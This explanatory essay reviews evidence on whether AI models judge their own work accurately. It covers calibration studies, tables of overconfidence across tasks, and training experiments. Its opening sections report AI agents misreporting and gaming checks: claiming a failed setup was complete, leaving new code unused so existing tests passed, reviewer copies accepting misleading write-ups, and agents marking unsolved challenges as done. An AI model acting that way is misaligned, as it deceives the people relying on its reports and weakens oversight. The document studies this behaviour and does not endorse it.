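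In one of his examples, a model ran a setup script for a set of development machines, the script printed errors showing that it had failed, and the model reported that the task was done. When Greenblatt found that the machines didn't work and asked about it, the model had already detected the errors. In another case, he asked for a program to be converted to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The model added new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without running the new functions. The model described this as an "additive approach". Greenblatt almost never saw a model report unprompted that it might have done a poor job.

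When Greenblatt asked the models directly, they often gave an accurate account. If he asked whether a model had completed all its instructions, it typically said at once that it hadn't. This suggests that much of the overselling was misreporting rather than misjudgment. But he also noticed that asking a model to look for issues can lead it to assume there must be one, so the question may have influenced some of the admissions. In many cases, he found it hard to tell whether a model was being misleading or had failed to understand its task.

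Separate reviewers helped but didn't solve the problem. Copies of the model assigned to review the work sometimes accepted a misleading write-up, in a few cases even after he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. With prompts tailored to the problem, he estimates he fixed about 80% of one aspect and 50% of another.

Greenblatt suspects that training is the main cause. When graders can't easily check work, they reward work that looks good, and a model can learn to silently skip the parts where failure would be obvious. He describes the usual cause as closer to habits and motivated reasoning than to deliberate deception. He didn't test this explanation, though it fits his observation that the problem is worst where checking is hardest.

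The report is based mainly on one person's use of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, along with impressions he had heard from others. He often ran agents unsupervised for long periods on tasks near the limit of what they could do, which he says probably made the problems more common and more visible. He gives no counts for comparing hard-to-check tasks with easy-to-check tasks of the same difficulty. Since hard-to-check tasks are often difficult in other ways, difficulty alone might explain part of the pattern.

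He thinks there is about a 70% chance that this behavior will be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it will be almost eliminated, on tasks that stretch future models as much as his tasks stretched these models. But he thinks similar behavior will very likely persist on tasks where even human experts often disagree.

The few readers who commented on Greenblatt's account mostly added to it. One pointed to AI Village, a public experiment in which agents had marked hacking challenges as completed without solving them and had used a chess program in a tournament between agents. Another predicted that automated safety research would contain a lot of cheating, but also real progress. The main opposing view comes from the AI companies. Anthropic described Mythos Preview, a later model, as "the best-aligned model that we have released to date". Greenblatt, relying only on public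 documents, guessed that it was somewhat, but not hugely, better than its predecessors.

Evidence on newer models is mixed. The agents running Opus 4.8 in the Kirgis study openly reported their failures on work that is very hard to check, which counts against a simple version of Greenblatt's claim. But they also had repeated reviews and instructions to double-check, much like the safeguards he had built for himself. In the Epoch experiment, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol exaggerated their results. In further runs, GPT-6 Astra used a method based on the human paper without mentioning the paper, which it had probably seen in training. In November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. This is another personal impression, but it describes a similar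 fault in a different company's model. The year covered by Greenblatt's forecast doesn't end until April 2027.

### Why a drawing may not reveal misreporting

A chatbot that rates its flawed drawing of a bicycle 9 out of 10 may be unable to see what is wrong with it. The user can detect this misjudgment by looking at the drawing. A single drawing leaves little to misreport, because misreporting usually involves something the user can't see, such as a skipped step, a failed script or a set of lucky reruns.

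If Greenblatt is right about the cause, training would discourage false claims where graders can easily catch them and leave them in place elsewhere. A model could then describe its drawings accurately but still overstate the quality of a legal memo, so a good result on drawings could be misleading. A model with poor vision might do the reverse, praising a bad drawing but openly listing everything it had left out of the memo.

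People often treat one lie as a sign of a person's character. Greenblatt writes that he would consider a human colleague pathologically dishonest for behaving like these models, but that traits that go together in people may not go together in AI. To learn whether a model misreports its work, a tester would need a task with parts that the model might skip and that the tester can check afterwards, such as a long list of seating requests, rather than a request to rate one picture.

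## Comparing the same models across different tasks

No published study appears to have ranked the same models on how badly they misjudge both their visible work and work only experts can check. Several studies have tested the same models on different kinds of task, mostly in text, and show whether the size of a model's overconfidence carries over between tasks and whether models keep their ranking. None tested whether a single misjudgment made the same model's next answer, on another subject, more likely to be wrong.

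### Eleven models on six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from five companies on six sets of questions and asked for the probability that each answer was right. BoolQ contains true-or-false trivia, and SciQ contains multiple-choice science questions. Another set has reading questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, and a fourth has logic puzzles from the LSAT, the law school admissions test. For HaluEval, the researchers supplied the answers, made about half of them false, and told the model that they were its own. The sixth set, LifeEval, asks how long people will live. The table gives averages over the 11 models.

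| | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT reading | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT puzzles | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| HaluEval | 52% | 69% | +17 |

Overall, Michael and colleagues report 88% confidence against 79% accuracy. Weighted equally, the six sets give 80% and 73%, and a mix with more logic puzzles would widen the gap. A model's average overconfidence therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model.

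All six sets are text, and none requires a specialist to mark it, so they can't show whether a model that misjudges its own drawings is also likely to misjudge its own tax advice. But if overconfidence barely carried over from one text quiz to another, it would be surprising if it carried over from drawings to tax advice.

### The hard-easy effect

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four. Psychologists have documented this hard-easy effect in people since the 1970s. But logic puzzles differ from science trivia in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary only the difficulty.

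In LifeEval, a model is given a person's sex and current age, such as a 25-year-old American man. It guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the true probability for any guess. On the hard version of the question, with a 1-year margin, the models were overconfident by about 25 percentage points: their average confidence was 34.2%, and the true probability was 9.6%. On the easy version, with a 20-year margin, the same models were underconfident by about 12 points, with an average confidence of 80.5% and a true probability of 92.0%.

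Between the two versions, the true probability changed by 82 points but confidence by only 46. A straight line through the two results gives

$$\text{conf} \approx 29 + 0.56 \times \text{acc}$$

and subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

$$\text{overconfidence} \approx 29 - 0.44 \times \text{acc}$$

Models that followed this rule would be well calibrated when they were right about 66% of the time, overconfident on harder tasks and underconfident on easier ones. Michael and colleagues give the same explanation, that confidence responds to difficulty, but less than accuracy does. This can produce the effect without vanity or a wish to please.

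The strength of the effect varied greatly between models. The researchers measured how many points a model's overconfidence rose for each point of added difficulty. The result would be 0 for a model that fully adjusted its confidence to the difficulty and about 1 for a model that never adjusted it. Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence averaged 80%, scored 0.996, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.05. The five models marketed as reasoning models averaged 0.17, and the other six averaged 0.73.

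Some reasoning models may have remembered the life tables from training. An AI judge found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found almost none in the answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, but those models still scored 0.18 and 0.33, so memory can't explain the whole difference.

A difference in difficulty between two tasks can hide a habit that a model has on both. Gemini 2.5 Flash stated 99% confidence on BoolQ and 97% on the LSAT puzzles, and it was right on 85% of the BoolQ questions and 97% of the puzzles. It was overconfident by 15 points on BoolQ and by 1 point on the puzzles. Among the 11 models, it was the second most overconfident on BoolQ and the second least on the puzzles, although it was nearly certain of its answers on both.

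Differences in ability can also create a link between overconfidence on one task and overconfidence on another. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was the most overconfident on BoolQ because it got the most answers wrong, even though only OpenAI's o3 stated lower confidence. A weak model will tend to look overconfident on every question set, because each one is harder for it than for stronger models.

### Do models keep their ranking?

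Michael and colleagues published accuracy and confidence for every model on every set but didn't test whether the models ranked in the same order on each set. The table lists each model's overconfidence in percentage points, from highest average to lowest.

| | SciQ | SAT | BoolQ | LSAT | LifeEval | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3 | +2 | +17 | +55 | +11 | +19 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1 | −6 | +12 | +51 | +19 | +12 |
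| Claude Haiku 3 | −10 | −21 | +12 | +38 | +27 | +37 |
| GPT-4o | −5 | −14 | +8 | +50 | +5 | +24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −5 | −16 | +8 | +26 | −4 | +44 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | −5 | −14 | +12 | +39 | −1 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −11 | −22 | +10 | +29 | +10 | +15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3 | −10 | +15 | +1 | +10 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −4 | −7 | +11 | +4 | +3 | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2 | −6 | +14 | +1 | 0 | +8 |
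| o3 | −15 | −22 | −3 | −15 | 0 | +2 |

The size of a model's overconfidence did not carry over from one task to another. Ten of the 11 models were overconfident on at least one set and underconfident on another, and every model's overconfidence varied by at least 18 points across the sets. GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 points on the logic puzzles and underconfident by 14 on the reading questions. Someone who subtracted those 50 points from its confidence on the reading questions would have expected about 30% of its answers to be right, but 93% were.

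The rankings were somewhat more consistent. Across the 15 possible pairs of the six sets, the rank correlation averages 0.35, ranging from −0.18 for BoolQ and HaluEval to 0.99 for SciQ and the SAT questions. With 11 models, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than about 0.62 less than one time in 20. Only the three pairs formed by SciQ, the SAT questions and BoolQ exceed that.

Much of the average correlation comes from two models. o3 was the least overconfident model on five of the six sets, and Llama 3.1 8B was the most overconfident on four. Among the other nine models, the average correlation falls to 0.03. Leaving out the extremes usually weakens a correlation, and nine models is a small sample. Still, a user who had seen one set of results could have picked out an unusually cautious model and an unusually overconfident one, but would have learned almost nothing about the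 order of the rest.

A rough estimate from these results puts the standard deviation of the general factor in the equation introduced earlier at about 6 points, and that of the part specific to one model on one task at about 11. The expected correlation between two tasks is therefore 0.22. This is lower than the average rank correlation because overconfidence on the LSAT puzzles varied so much between models that those puzzles dominate the estimate. The task effect alone accounts for about half of the variation in the table.

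Accuracy barely varies between models on two of the sets. The researchers fixed it at 52% on HaluEval, and on LifeEval the models all scored between 48% and 55%, close to the best possible score of 57%. Differences in overconfidence on these sets therefore come almost entirely from stated confidence. The rank correlation between models' overconfidence on the two sets is 0.34. Claude Haiku 3 was near the top on both. Claude Sonnet 4 was the least overconfident model on LifeEval but the most overconfident on HaluEval, where its average confidence was 96% even though nearly half the answers were false. The HaluEval prompt presented the answers as the model's own, which raised models' confidence in experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. Sonnet 4 may be especially prone to this bias, but no one seems to have tested this.

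### From text to pictures

None of those sets included images. *UniJev* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested five general-purpose models on 764 text questions, 1,858 questions about images and 502 about videos. The text questions mostly involved classifying a passage or drawing a conclusion from it, and the image questions covered photographs, documents, screens and games. *UniJev* measured confidence as the probability each model assigned internally to the option it chose, not as a figure the model stated. The table gives each model's overconfidence in percentage points.

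| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | +16.0 | +12.3 | +30.9 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | +12.9 | +5.1 | +8.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +6.0 | +4.4 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | +1.2 | +1.9 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | −0.5 | −0.9 | +6.2 |

The five models rank in the same order on text and images, which would happen by chance one time in 120. The text and image questions were different problems, unlike in the earlier comparison by Xuan and colleagues, so the match can't come from models failing the same problems twice. This is probably the best available evidence that models keep their ranking from images to text.

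The comparison covers only five models, three of them from one company. Their order changed on video, where the largest Qwen model moved from last to third. The Qwen models also differ so little that their order could change with another set of questions. None of the models was judging its own drawing.

Wang and colleagues also found a reversal within one model, a small Qwen model they trained to choose among listed answers. Among its most confident answers, the model was underconfident on images and overconfident on text. About half of its image answers had a confidence between 90% and 95%, and nearly all of these were right. Only 70% of its text answers with more than 95% confidence were right. Someone who had checked only its image answers would probably have trusted these text answers too much. But there were few such text answers, and the contrast doesn't apply to the model's less confident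 answers.

*VMMU* (2025) gave four models Vietnamese multiple-choice questions, many with images, and asked how confident they were. Michael and colleagues had tested three of the same models, which allows another comparison.

| | Confidence on *VMMU* | Average confidence on the six text sets | ECE on *VMMU* | Average ECE on the six text sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 84% | 0.34 | 0.09 |
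| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76% | 81% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| o3 | 57% | 72% | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The three models rank in the same order on stated confidence across tasks, though this would happen by chance one time in six. Their order on calibration error changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest error on *VMMU* and the smallest on the text sets. Its near certainty was close to its accuracy on the text questions, which it usually got right, but well above its accuracy on the harder Vietnamese ones.

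The same reasoning applies to o3, which was also among the best-calibrated models in Xuan and colleagues' visual tests. Its caution improves its calibration on hard questions but worsens it on easy ones. On SciQ it stated 83% confidence, got 98% right and had the worst calibration error of all 11 models. A user could have learned from a visual test that o3 tends to state low confidence, which was also true on text, but the conclusion that o3 is well calibrated would have held only where the text questions were also hard.

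Reasoning may also affect the two kinds of task differently. In Michael and colleagues' tests, reasoning models adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of LifeEval much better than the other models did. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning makes models more overconfident about pictures, and contrasts this with an earlier text-only study in which reasoning improved calibration. It suggests that a chain of reasoning can end in a firm conclusion even if the picture was unclear at the start. If so, training a model to reason for longer might improve its self-assessment on text but worsen it on pictures, though the results for o3 suggest that this isn't inevitable.

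### Confidence as a trait of the model

The comparison with *VMMU* is weak evidence that a model's usual level of confidence is more stable than its overconfidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) provides stronger evidence, though only for a single task. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, answered an exam question about happiness by hand. Six models tried to match each answer to its writer's age and gender and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. The task was deliberately misleading, because the 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer and the 45-year-old wrote about hockey tickets.

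When the models saw the answers without any background, Claude Fable 5 matched 94% correctly, with an average stated confidence of 67%. DeepSeek V4 matched 23% correctly, below the one-third expected from guessing, with an average stated confidence of 88%. Lee repeated the task with different wording, such as telling the models that the answers came from a biology exam. The next table combines four versions of the task and shows how closely each model's confidence followed its correctness.

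| | Average confidence | Standard deviation | Correlation with being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.3 | 5.7 | −0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88.0 | 5.2 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | 7.6 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73.3 | 8.0 | −0.21 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.7 | 7.0 | +0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4 | 12.6 | −0.02 |

Differences between models accounted for about 60% of the variation in stated confidence. Within any one model, whether the answer was right accounted for at most 7% of the variation. The 7% was for GPT-4o, which was more confident when it was wrong. A confidence rating alone would therefore allow a fair guess at which model gave it, but not at whether the answer was right. Lee calls confidence a trait of the model rather than a signal about the item.

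That conclusion fits the image experiments of Yang and colleagues. When they replaced a small model's answer with a different one, the model's confidence often barely changed, and they found the same pattern with five methods of estimating confidence. If a model's confidence hardly depends on the answer, it must come from something else, and the model's general habits are an obvious candidate.

Lee used three short texts on one topic, chosen to mislead, so the results show that each model's confidence stayed at its own level when the wording changed, but not that it would stay there on a different task. The best available check on that is to follow one model through separate studies. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average confidence in Lee's test. On Humanity's Last Exam, its calibration error was close to what it would have been if it had claimed certainty about every answer. In a study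 by Cacioli, it kept 97% of its answers when offered the chance to withdraw them. The model seemed sure of itself on all three of these very different tasks. A stable trait would produce this pattern, although one model picked out after the results were known proves little.

Even if a model's confidence stayed the same across tasks, the size of its overconfidence wouldn't be predictable. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 62% in Lee's test. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a version of the same model, also gave itself an average chance of 62% on the open mathematical conjectures described in the previous section. Sol's confidence was only 1 point above its accuracy in Lee's test without background information, but Sol Ultra was overconfident by 52 points on the conjectures. The two averages match partly by coincidence, since Sol Ultra listed only conjectures to which it gave at least an even chance.

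Another kind of evidence for a trait is a link between two forms of bad behavior. In 2026, researchers tested how often 20 models cheated on agentic tasks and how often they invented answers to unanswerable questions, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't exist. Models that invented answers more often also tended to cheat more often on one of the agentic tests, with a highly significant rank correlation. A layperson can easily make up an impossible question, whereas cheating in a long piece of work may be hard even for a specialist to notice. This result therefore comes closer than most to linking an easily checked failure with one that few people can check.

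The researchers interpreted the correlation cautiously because it came from the extremes. Every model that invented answers very often also cheated a lot, but the models in the middle showed no clear pattern. Their second measure of overconfidence, which they considered cleaner, was whether a model mentioned a known fault when describing its own work. It correlated only moderately with cheating, and 20 models were too few to establish a correlation of that size. The researchers counted this as evidence against a general tendency to bluff.

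They also suggested that the link might come from differences between companies. Models from OpenAI and Google tended to do badly on both tests, while Claude Opus 4.5, from Anthropic, did well on both. Perhaps Anthropic works harder on both problems, in which case neither behavior causes the other and no single trait causes both. The link would still help someone choosing between chatbots, because it concerns how models rank. But if company differences explain the whole link, a user who already knows which company made a model would learn nothing more by asking it an impossible question.

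### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The comparisons so far mostly concern models' average confidence. Whether their discrimination carries over between tasks is a separate question. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models 524 questions in six areas. Some questions involved working out rules about made-up words, recognizing what a speaker implied, or deciding which of two similar numbers was larger. After each answer, the model could keep or withdraw it. Its score was the share of wrong answers it withdrew minus the share of right answers it withdrew. A model that withdrew 50% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones would score 40 points, and one that withdrew both at the same rate would score zero.

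A model's score often varied greatly between areas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best average, 39 points, but ranged from 8 on made-up words to 93 on comparing numbers. GLM-5 scored zero on a set of factual claims and 59 on social understanding. Cacioli grouped the models by whether they kept almost everything, withdrew almost everything, or withdrew selectively. Twelve of the 20 didn't stay in the same group across all six areas.

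The eight that did were mostly extreme cases, as in Michael and colleagues' results. Four Gemini models and one Qwen model kept nearly all their answers in every area, and DeepSeek-R1 withdrew nearly all of its. Only the other two withdrew answers selectively in every area.

A standard statistic, Cronbach's alpha, makes it possible to estimate how closely the areas were related. For *k* tasks with an average correlation of $\bar{r}$ between them,

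$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

Cacioli reports an alpha of 0.54 for the six areas. Solving for the average correlation gives

$$\bar{r} = \frac{0.54}{6 - 5 \times 0.54} = 0.16$$

He also divided the areas into two groups of three and found a correlation of 0.51 between the groups, which implies a correlation of about 0.26 between single areas. This is close to the 0.22 estimated from Michael and colleagues' results, although one study measured discrimination and the other overconfidence. The true correlations may be higher, because each model answered each question only once and some areas had few questions, so chance would have hidden some of any real consistency. The classifications also depend heavily on where the category boundaries are set, since moving them by five points changes the category of nine or ten of the 20 models.

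The way a model is asked about its confidence can greatly affect the result. In Cacioli's test, DeepSeek-R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although nearly all of them were right. When Michael and colleagues asked it for probabilities, its stated confidence on the LSAT puzzles averaged 99.7%. The questions were different, but the results are too far apart for a user to infer a single level of confidence from one test. The choice to keep or withdraw an answer may partly measure how a model responds to being offered the option to withdraw.

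Whether a model judges its work before or after answering may matter too. In one area, models decided before answering whether to go ahead, ask for a hint or decline. Across the 20 models, the share of questions answered directly had a correlation of only 0.17 with scores for withdrawing wrong answers afterwards (plausible range −0.29 to 0.57). Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best at withdrawing wrong answers but answered 98.6% of the questions directly. With 20 models, a moderate link could easily have gone undetected, but these results don't justify assuming that a chatbot good at reviewing its finished work will also say in advance when a job is beyond it.

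The correlation between the models' accuracy and discrimination in Cacioli's figures is 0.16, so the two are almost unrelated. This doesn't support his further claim that the models' rankings on them are largely inverted, with more accurate models worse at recognizing their errors. He cites a similar inversion in his earlier work, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, as confirmation, but he has since corrected the marking and withdrawn that finding.

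The corrected version of that earlier study also gives results by subject, which are relevant to work that users can't check. The table shows how informative the four small models' confidence was about whether their trivia answers were right. Higher scores mean the confidence was more informative.

| | Llama 3 8B (base) | Llama 3 8B (instruct) | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop culture | 0.331 | 0.345 | 0.303 | 0.275 |
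| Sports | 0.269 | 0.350 | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Arts and literature | 0.324 | 0.314 | 0.213 | 0.191 |
| History and politics | 0.297 | 0.244 | 0.192 | 0.143 |
| Geography | 0.284 | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.084 |
| Science and technology | 0.256 | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.079 |

Science and technology had the lowest score for all four models. Gemma 2's confidence was about three and a half times as informative on films and music as it was on science. Even within a single trivia quiz, the size of the score didn't carry over from one subject to another. Someone who judged Gemma 2 by its score on films and music would have overestimated how informative its confidence was on science, the subject where many users most need help.

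The ranking was steadier, with Gemma 2 last in all six subjects and the two Llama models in the first two places in five of them. But on Natural Questions, a second set of questions, Mistral came last and Gemma 2 came third. Marking errors may still be distorting the ranking. When people checked a sample of answers that the corrected marker had rejected, they found that 18% were right, and this rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4.

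## Training and probing experiments: does good self-assessment carry over?

Comparisons between existing models can show that two kinds of overconfidence occur together, but not why. Experiments that change a model get closer to the cause. Suppose a company retrains a chatbot, using no legal material, until it stops overrating its drawings. Its overconfidence on tax law should also fall if a single mechanism governs its self-assessment on every subject, but should stay the same if the mechanisms are separate.

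Successful transfer would support a shared mechanism, but the chatbot might just have learned to state lower confidence about everything. That would improve its calibration on subjects where it had been overconfident and worsen it where its confidence had been about right. Better discrimination on the new subject is therefore stronger evidence than better calibration, because lowering every confidence level by the same amount doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

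Failed transfer is harder to interpret. A chatbot might learn to say "60%" after every drawing but stay overconfident on other tasks. Untrained models could also rank in the same order for self-assessment on drawings and tax law for some other reason, such as some companies working harder on both. Even successful transfer doesn't guarantee a correlation between models, because the mechanism could be equally strong in all of them.

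### Applying one subject's correction to another

The simplest experiments leave the model alone and correct its confidence afterwards with a calibrator, a formula that turns raw confidence into a corrected figure. Researchers fit the formula on questions with known answers and then apply it to new ones. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, tested whether a calibrator fitted on one set of questions works on another. For a raw confidence of $\mu$, the corrected figure is

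$$\mu' = \sigma\bigl(w \cdot \text{logit}(\mu) + b\bigr)$$

The logit turns a probability into log-odds, σ turns log-odds back into a probability, and *w* and *b* are the two numbers to fit. With *w* = 1 and *b* = −1, a confidence of 90% becomes 77% and a confidence of 70% becomes 46%. If *w* is positive, the answers keep the same ranking by confidence, so the formula can correct the level of confidence but can't improve discrimination.

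Five openly available models answered questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA and the reading comprehension test SQuAD 2.0. One measure of raw confidence was how many of 20 sampled answers agreed in meaning. Another model then rewrote each answer with hedges such as "probably" to match the corrected confidence, and three models, used in place of human readers, judged how sure the rewritten answer sounded. The table shows the average ECE of this perceived confidence, calculated from the published reductions.

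| Calibrator fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibrator | 0.206 | 0.316 | 0.369 |
| MMLU | 0.104 | 0.219 | 0.245 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.125 | 0.131 | 0.186 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.125 | 0.136 | 0.203 |

Every calibrator borrowed from another dataset helped. Transfer worked best between SQuAD and TruthfulQA, where the models' raw confidence was too high by 33 points on both. On MMLU it was too high by only 18 points, so the MMLU calibrator corrected too little on the other two sets. Across their measures of confidence, Yeh and colleagues found that the more similar the bias on two sets, the closer a borrowed calibrator came to matching one fitted on the target set.

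A calibrator trained on a different dataset sometimes did better than one trained on the dataset being tested. On TruthfulQA, the SQuAD calibrator left a slightly smaller error than TruthfulQA's own. The difference was larger when the researchers measured raw confidence by word probabilities (an error of 0.14 against 0.21). They suggest that a dataset with a weak bias gives its own calibrator too little to learn from. That doesn't explain this case well, because the bias on TruthfulQA was not much weaker than on SQuAD.

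Their explanation mainly addressed the result on MMLU, where the TruthfulQA calibrator cut the error by 62% and MMLU's own calibrator cut it by only 50%. But the published figures imply that the first reduction started from an error of 0.33 and the second from 0.21. MMLU's own calibrator ended with the smaller error, as the table shows.

A correction learned from a chatbot's drawings would also work for its tax advice if the chatbot overrated both by a similar amount. To find out whether it does, someone would have to grade its tax advice.

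### Training models to state their confidence

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state their confidence in their answers to college-level questions (MMLU-Pro), school mathematics (GSM8K) and trivia (TriviaQA). For each question, they sampled ten answers, counted how many matched the most common one, and looked up how often answers with that much agreement were right. If answers with eight matches out of ten were right 35% of the time, the model learned to give such an answer with a confidence of about 35%. The models trained on their own most common answers, right or wrong, so the training had little effect on accuracy in most cases.

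The next table gives GPT-4.1 mini's ECE after training on one set and testing on another.

| Trained on | Tested on MMLU-Pro | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| TriviaQA | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

Calibration carried over in every case, though unevenly. Training on MMLU-Pro left a smaller calibration error on TriviaQA than training on TriviaQA itself. Calibration transferred worst from trivia to mathematics, partly because GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy in mathematics fell from 21% to 6%.

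Discrimination, measured by AUROC, carried over less. Training on GSM8K raised AUROC on GSM8K from 0.53 to 0.76, but training on the other two sets raised it only to 0.61 and 0.63. Training on GSM8K also lowered AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.75 to 0.71. So much of what carried over was a more realistic level of confidence rather than a better sense of which answers were wrong.

The researchers then trained each model on all three sets together and tested it on questions about law, medicine and common misconceptions.

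| | GPT-4.1 mini, ECE | GPT-4.1 mini, AUROC | Llama 3.1 70B, ECE | Llama 3.1 70B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (law) | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.34 → 0.08 | 0.60 → 0.64 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.27 → 0.09 | 0.54 → 0.71 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.08 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.67 |

The improvements in law and medicine are encouraging, because few laypeople could check those answers. But MMLU-Pro includes questions on law and health, so neither subject was entirely new to the models. Calibration on TruthfulQA got worse for both models.

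Differences in difficulty may explain why. The researchers had removed many of the questions that the models answered consistently, which left mostly hard ones. Before training, GPT-4.1 mini got between 21% and 49% of these right across the sets, compared with 58% of the legal questions, 69% of the medical ones and 81% of those in TruthfulQA. Both models' calibration improved most on law, where they were least accurate, and got worse on TruthfulQA, where they were most accurate. We would expect this pattern if the training had partly taught the models to state lower confidence about everything. But that can't be the whole explanation, because discrimination also improved.

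Steyvers and colleagues also showed models two questions at a time and asked which one they were more likely to get right. Training a model to make these comparisons didn't improve its confidence ratings, and training it to give ratings didn't improve its comparisons. Training on both raised GPT-4.1 mini's AUROC a little further, to 0.66 in law and 0.79 in medicine. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that a model trained on only one of these tasks learns a separate routine for it. However, both judgments could draw on the same internal estimate of how hard each question is, and training might change only how the model turns that estimate into a rating or a choice.

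If training doesn't carry over between two ways of asking about the same questions, it may not carry over from drawings to tax law either. Grading a picture out of 10 and giving a percentage for a tax answer differ in both format and subject.

Cacioli (2026) ran a narrower test in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*. After publishing his hypotheses, he trained Llama 3 8B on 651 science examples to be more confident when it was right. The gap between its average confidence in right and wrong answers doubled in science. It also grew by about half in history and geography and by a fifth in arts, so the training affected subjects it hadn't covered.

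Yet its discrimination, measured by meta-*d′*, didn't detectably improve, even in science. The gap can widen without becoming more informative. If a model's confidence ratings all became twice as far apart, the gap would double but the answers would stay in the same order. The study was also too small to settle whether discrimination improved. In science, meta-*d′* was 0.12 lower than without the training and 0.04 lower than after training on the same number of examples from all four subjects, but the plausible range for the second difference runs from 0.46 lower to 0.42 higher.

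When Cacioli ran the untrained model on the same 3,000 questions with its numbers stored more precisely, arts went from the lowest M-ratio of the four subjects to the highest. The subjects' order by AUROC didn't change. An apparent failure of good self-assessment to carry over from one subject to another could therefore come from the choice of measure.

### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

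A wrong answer about a picture can come from misreading the picture or from reasoning badly about it. The training method in *VL-Calibration* teaches a model to rate these separately. The model describes the picture and states its confidence in the description ($c_{\text{vis}}$). It then works through the problem, states its confidence in the reasoning ($c_{\text{reas}}$), and answers. The harmonic mean combines the two scores into an overall confidence:

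$$\Phi = \frac{2\,c_{\text{vis}}\,c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}} + c_{\text{reas}}}$$

If the model is 90% sure of what it saw and 30% sure of its reasoning, the result is

$$\Phi = \frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 + 0.3} = \frac{0.54}{1.2} = 0.45$$

The ordinary average of 0.9 and 0.3 is 0.60. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower score, which is sensible because one bad step can ruin an answer. But it isn't a true probability. If both steps had to succeed and their errors were unrelated, the chance of a right answer would be 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27.

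During training, the model attempts each problem several times, and the method reinforces attempts that earn an above-average reward. The reward is one point for a right answer or zero for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the model's overall confidence. At an overall confidence of 0.45, a right answer loses about 0.30 and a wrong one about 0.20.

Visual confidence needs a target of its own, but nobody had marked the descriptions as right or wrong. The researchers therefore estimated how firmly each description rested on its picture. They hid 80% of the picture and measured how much the probabilities of the words in the description changed. A large change suggests that the description depended on the picture and not on a guess about what such pictures usually contain. They combined this change, $D_{\text{KL}}$, with the entropy *H* of the word probabilities, which is low when the model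 has little doubt about its wording:

$$S_{\text{vis}} = \log D_{\text{KL}} - \log H$$

They rescaled $S_{\text{vis}}$ to run from 0 to 1 and reduced the reward when the stated visual confidence differed from the rescaled value. For poor attempts, they also increased the penalty by up to 10% on words in the description that had little visual support.

The researchers added these parts to Qwen3-VL-4B one at a time, so the gain from the separation itself is visible. The figures are averages.

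| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52% | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Trained with one confidence score | 70% | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Two scores, no target for visual confidence | 70% | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Two scores with a target for visual confidence | 72% | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Full method, with larger penalties for unsupported words | 73% | 0.10 | 0.76 |

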